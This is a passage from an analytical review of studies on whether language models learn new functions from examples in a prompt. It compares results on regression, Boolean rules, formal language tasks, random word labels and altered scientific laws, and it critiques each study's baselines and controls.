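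The Qwen models' errors fell faster on smooth functions than on rough ones. This is better evidence that the models used the inputs, because a model that ignored them would do equally well on both.

The researchers were particularly impressed that errors with four inputs were not noticeably higher than with one. But 49 examples are very sparse in four dimensions. The nearest is typically almost 7 units from the query, and under the smooth kernel, as the paper prints it, outputs at points that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.06. Even an ideal predictor could hardly improve on answering zero, so matching Gaussian-process regression here is easy. If errors with one input were really no lower, the models gained little from the examples there either.

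Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters sometimes had a lower error than the nearest-neighbour method. The Gemma models did better, and the Mistral models did very poorly, the larger one apparently worse than the smaller. Since the nearest-neighbour method never beats a constant answer in this test, any model with a higher error than that method would have done better by always answering zero.

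### Expectations about smoothness

The same study calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels, to investigate which kinds of function the models tend to predict. The roughest kernel fitted the predictions best for functions of one input, and the smoothest fitted best for functions of three or four inputs. Correcting for the measure's bias towards rough kernels weakened the one-input result, but short length scales, which describe functions that vary quickly, still fitted better than long ones.

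A few extreme answers may have distorted these results. On smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions had an average log-likelihood of −195 under the smooth kernel at the shortest length scale and −6,390 at the longest. A prediction z standard deviations from the expected value lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2, so −6,390 corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of about 113 standard deviations. A few extreme answers could produce that average even if it poorly reflects the model's usual expectations.

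The researchers then trained the models further on smooth functions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which showed the model correct answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for being close to the correct value. Both methods brought errors closer to those of Gaussian-process regression. On rough functions, supervised fine-tuning tended to make the predictions less probable under the kernels, while reinforcement learning made them more probable. The researchers see this as some evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a more general skill.

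After this extra training, smooth functions are part of the training class, so only the rough functions can test generalisation. Better scores may also have causes other than generalisation. When the researchers repeated the training on a Llama model, its predictions became more probable under every kernel, which they attribute mainly to less noisy answers.

### Logical rules

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested models on functions that take a list of zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. For example, a conjunction might return one only if the second and seventh bits are one and the sixth is zero. They trained small transformers on such functions from scratch, then gave similar tasks to pretrained models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. They report that the pretrained models could compete with the nearest-neighbour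 method.

The researchers argue that the models must have learned from the examples, because there are too many possible functions to memorise. For 28 bits, there are 3²⁸ conjunctions, or about 23 trillion. But rules built from "and", "or" and "not" are common in text and computer code, so the models' training data includes rules of this kind.

Nearest neighbour is also a low standard for these functions. The experiments on small transformers show how low. For conjunctions of 28 bits, with up to 69 examples in the prompt:

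| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 69.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.3% |
| Neural network fitted to the examples | 94.0% |
| Transformer trained on conjunctions | 100% |

A model could match nearest neighbour and still be far from finding the rule.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict new cases and to state the rule behind the examples. Each case had seven or eight attributes, each with a value of low, medium or high, and only a few attributes mattered. Each rule required all of several conditions, any one of them, or at least a set number of them. After 100 or 200 examples, four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters predicted new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, accuracy was 50% to 63%. None of the models ever identified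 exactly the attributes that mattered, and they typically listed almost all of the attributes.

So the models had learned something useful from the examples that they could not state. It could have been part of the rule, or only which examples were similar to the query. Scoring a nearest-neighbour predictor on the same prompts would help to tell which.

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to state "at least m" rules and to make predictions. The share of rules it recovered rose from zero to 97%, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. It did about as well on "all" and "any" rules, which the researchers treat as unseen forms. But "all of four conditions" means "at least four of four", and "any" means "at least one". Unless the training excluded those thresholds, these rules belonged to the training class.

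### Formal tasks with shifted inputs

The largest of these experiments produced results less favourable to language models. de Wynter ran nine tasks on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string contains "abcabb" or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. In the ninth, the model had to give the final balance of a vending machine. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had fully learned a task would score 95%.

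The first column of scores gives the four models' average score with the type of prompt that produced the highest average. The second gives the highest score of any single model. The last gives the best score from three conventional methods: a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

| Task | Best average | Best single model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 96% | 87% |
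| Check that a path visits every point of a graph once | 89% | 93% | not run |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Check for an even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Connect two parts of a maze path | 77% | 83% | not run |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Check a maze solution | 63% | 70% | not run |
| Check that one string reverses another | 61% | 77% | 72% |
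| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | 20% | not run |

Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples. No prompt contained more than 100, so accuracy might have kept rising with more. The comparison with conventional methods is uneven because those methods had a training set of 2,000 examples.

de Wynter stresses the gap of 31 percentage points between finding "abcabb" and checking a maze solution. The two tasks are related in the sense that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do both. That doesn't make them equally hard for a language model, which has to read a two-dimensional maze as a line of text. Running the conventional methods on the mazes would have shown whether those tasks were harder for other learners too.

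Some of the improvement with more examples came from learning how to format the answer. When the prompts contained examples but no description of the task, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 28% over the nine tasks. Guessing would average about 44%, but GPT-4 Turbo scored lower because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

Another result suggests that the models learned fairly little from the labels. When every example shown to GPT-4o had the answer "no", its average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mix of answers. Such examples give little indication of where the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies, so the model must have relied heavily on other information, such as the task description or what it already knew.

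To test robustness, de Wynter changed the probabilities used to generate the test inputs, making the inputs less and less like the examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell, most steeply when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning: the slope was −1.4 for those prompts and −0.4 for prompts with only examples. If these slopes are in percentage points per test set, accuracy fell by about 6 and 2 points, respectively, over the five sets.

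This changes the inputs but not the function. Most of the tasks are also standard computer science exercises, so they were probably in the models' training data. The experiment therefore tests how well models perform mostly familiar tasks on unfamiliar inputs, not whether they can learn a new kind of function. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better, though still unevenly.

### Random labels for words

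Wang and colleagues got the most negative result when they asked Llama-3-8B to sort words into ten classes. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B. To determine each word's correct label, the researchers calculated ten randomly weighted sums of the first 30 numbers and chose the label that went with the largest sum. The labels were ten unrelated tokens, so the meaning of the words gave no direct clue to the right answer.

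Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. In a second version, the prompt kept repeating the same ten words and their labels, so the model only had to find a word's earlier occurrence and copy its label. Llama-3-8B did much better on this version. The older Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, and its accuracy on the copying version rose quickly after the tenth example, when the repeats began.

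Wang and colleagues conclude that real language models may struggle to learn new mappings from a prompt. But the first version of the test may have been nearly impossible, because a learner that doesn't know which 30 of the 4,096 numbers matter has to search all of them for a weak signal. If these numbers vary independently and by similar amounts, a simple classifier that compares the query with the average embedding of each class would reach only about 13% accuracy after 200 examples.

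The same classifier would get roughly half of the queries right on the 20-number version that the researchers' small transformer solved. A fair control would be a model trained on the full 4,096-number version, or at least a conventional classifier run on the prompts that Llama received.

### Why the results disagree

The pattern of successes and failures is more likely due to how the inputs were presented than to how novel the functions were. Llama-3-8B failed on a linear rule, one of the most familiar forms, while Claude 3 Opus came first on a less familiar one, a line with two waves added. Claude received its inputs as printed numbers, but Llama's were part of word embeddings, and training on ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model to treat the first 30 numbers of an embedding as quantities in a calculation. Printing 30 numbers as text and classifying them by the same kind of random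 rule would test this explanation.

Smoothness also matters, because a model with 50 examples of a smooth function of one variable can estimate a new output from the outputs of nearby inputs. Among random points in 4,096 dimensions, no example is close unless the same word appears twice. A model that only interpolates between neighbours would therefore do well on the wave function but fail on the task given to Llama.

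The studies also used different baselines. Vacareanu and colleagues ranked models against regression programs at default settings, Bhattamishra and colleagues used nearest neighbour, and de Wynter used methods trained on far more examples. An accuracy of 81% on conjunctions would count as a success against nearest neighbour but a failure against a neural network fitted to the same data.

The models also differed greatly in ability. On the same linear functions, GPT-4's error was 16 times that of Claude 3 Opus. Wang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their result would be weak evidence about stronger models even if the task were fair.

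The table applies the verdicts from the section on controls to each study.

| Study | Closest familiar functions | What its controls allow one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vacareanu and colleagues | Straight lines and products of two inputs | Cannot tell: R is close to 0 for the main successes |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Rules of the same form | The models had not memorised the particular function, but may have copied from similar examples |
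| *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* | Simple curves, over short distances | The Qwen models made some use of the inputs, and local smoothing could explain it |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules of the same form | Models can predict better than their stated rules, but the kinds of rule were familiar |
| de Wynter | Mostly the tasks themselves | Accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs, with no verdict on new functions |
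| Wang and colleagues | Linear classifiers | Cannot tell: the task may be too hard |

None of these studies shows learning in the strict sense, and none rules it out.

### Altered laws and the models of 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 test much stronger models on scientific laws that differ from the real ones. In *DiscoverPhysics*, published in May, a model studies a simulated world whose forces may fade unusually fast with distance, change over time or come from invisible particles. It chooses where to place test particles, observes how they move, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It can also call a tool that fits the constants in its proposed law.

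A model passes a world if its prediction error is below 10% of the variance and another language model, using a rubric written by experts, scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 26% of the 22 worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% with one attempt and 36% with five. No open-weight model passed more than about 9%, even with five attempts.

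GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the eleven models, typically around 0.2% of the variance, so most of its failures must have come from its explanations. The researchers think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants. Claude Opus 4.7 improved more as it ran more experiments. Both models had the most trouble with worlds with hidden structure, such as unseen particles or extra dimensions.

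These worlds are unusual, but some of their features are not new. For example, physicists have long studied forces that fade exponentially with distance. The researchers describe the worlds as curated rather than genuinely novel. A model could pass the test in some of them by recognising a law from a less common part of physics.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, from September, addresses this problem more directly by measuring what the models remember. The researchers collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with a published formula. Before showing the models any data, they asked each one to write the formula from a description of the variables alone. All fourteen models wrote the correct formula for 11 of the problems, and no model did for 46 others.

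The researchers then changed the structure of each formula, for instance by adding a term that makes earthquake shaking weaken faster with distance. The models could query a noisy simulator of the altered law and had to find the complete equation. They had the scientific context and could run Python code.

Memory helped the models find the published part of the equation. On average, they recovered that part in 92% of the problems whose formula every model knew and 61% of those whose formula none knew. But they recovered the complete law in 12% to 13% of problems whether or not they remembered the original formula. In the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models found the textbook formula, but none found the added structure.

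GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, never found a complete law. GPT-6 found 42% of the laws, and 39% of those based on formulas that no model could recall, so its success depended very little on remembering the published formulas. It can't have remembered the altered laws themselves, because the researchers had only just created them.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can go beyond the formulas it remembers, but it does not establish learning in the strict sense. Language models proposed the changes to the laws, and simple, physically plausible changes were more likely to be selected, so the added terms were probably of familiar kinds. On the ladder of novelty, most of these laws are new combinations of known parts.

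GPT-6 could also choose its own data and compare many formulas in code, so its score doesn't measure the network's ability to fit a function directly. The researchers chose not to compare the models with conventional programs that search for equations, so we don't know how well such a program would do with the same data. The results don't show how well GPT-6 would do if it had to read 50 pairs of numbers and answer at once, as Claude 3 Opus did in 2024.
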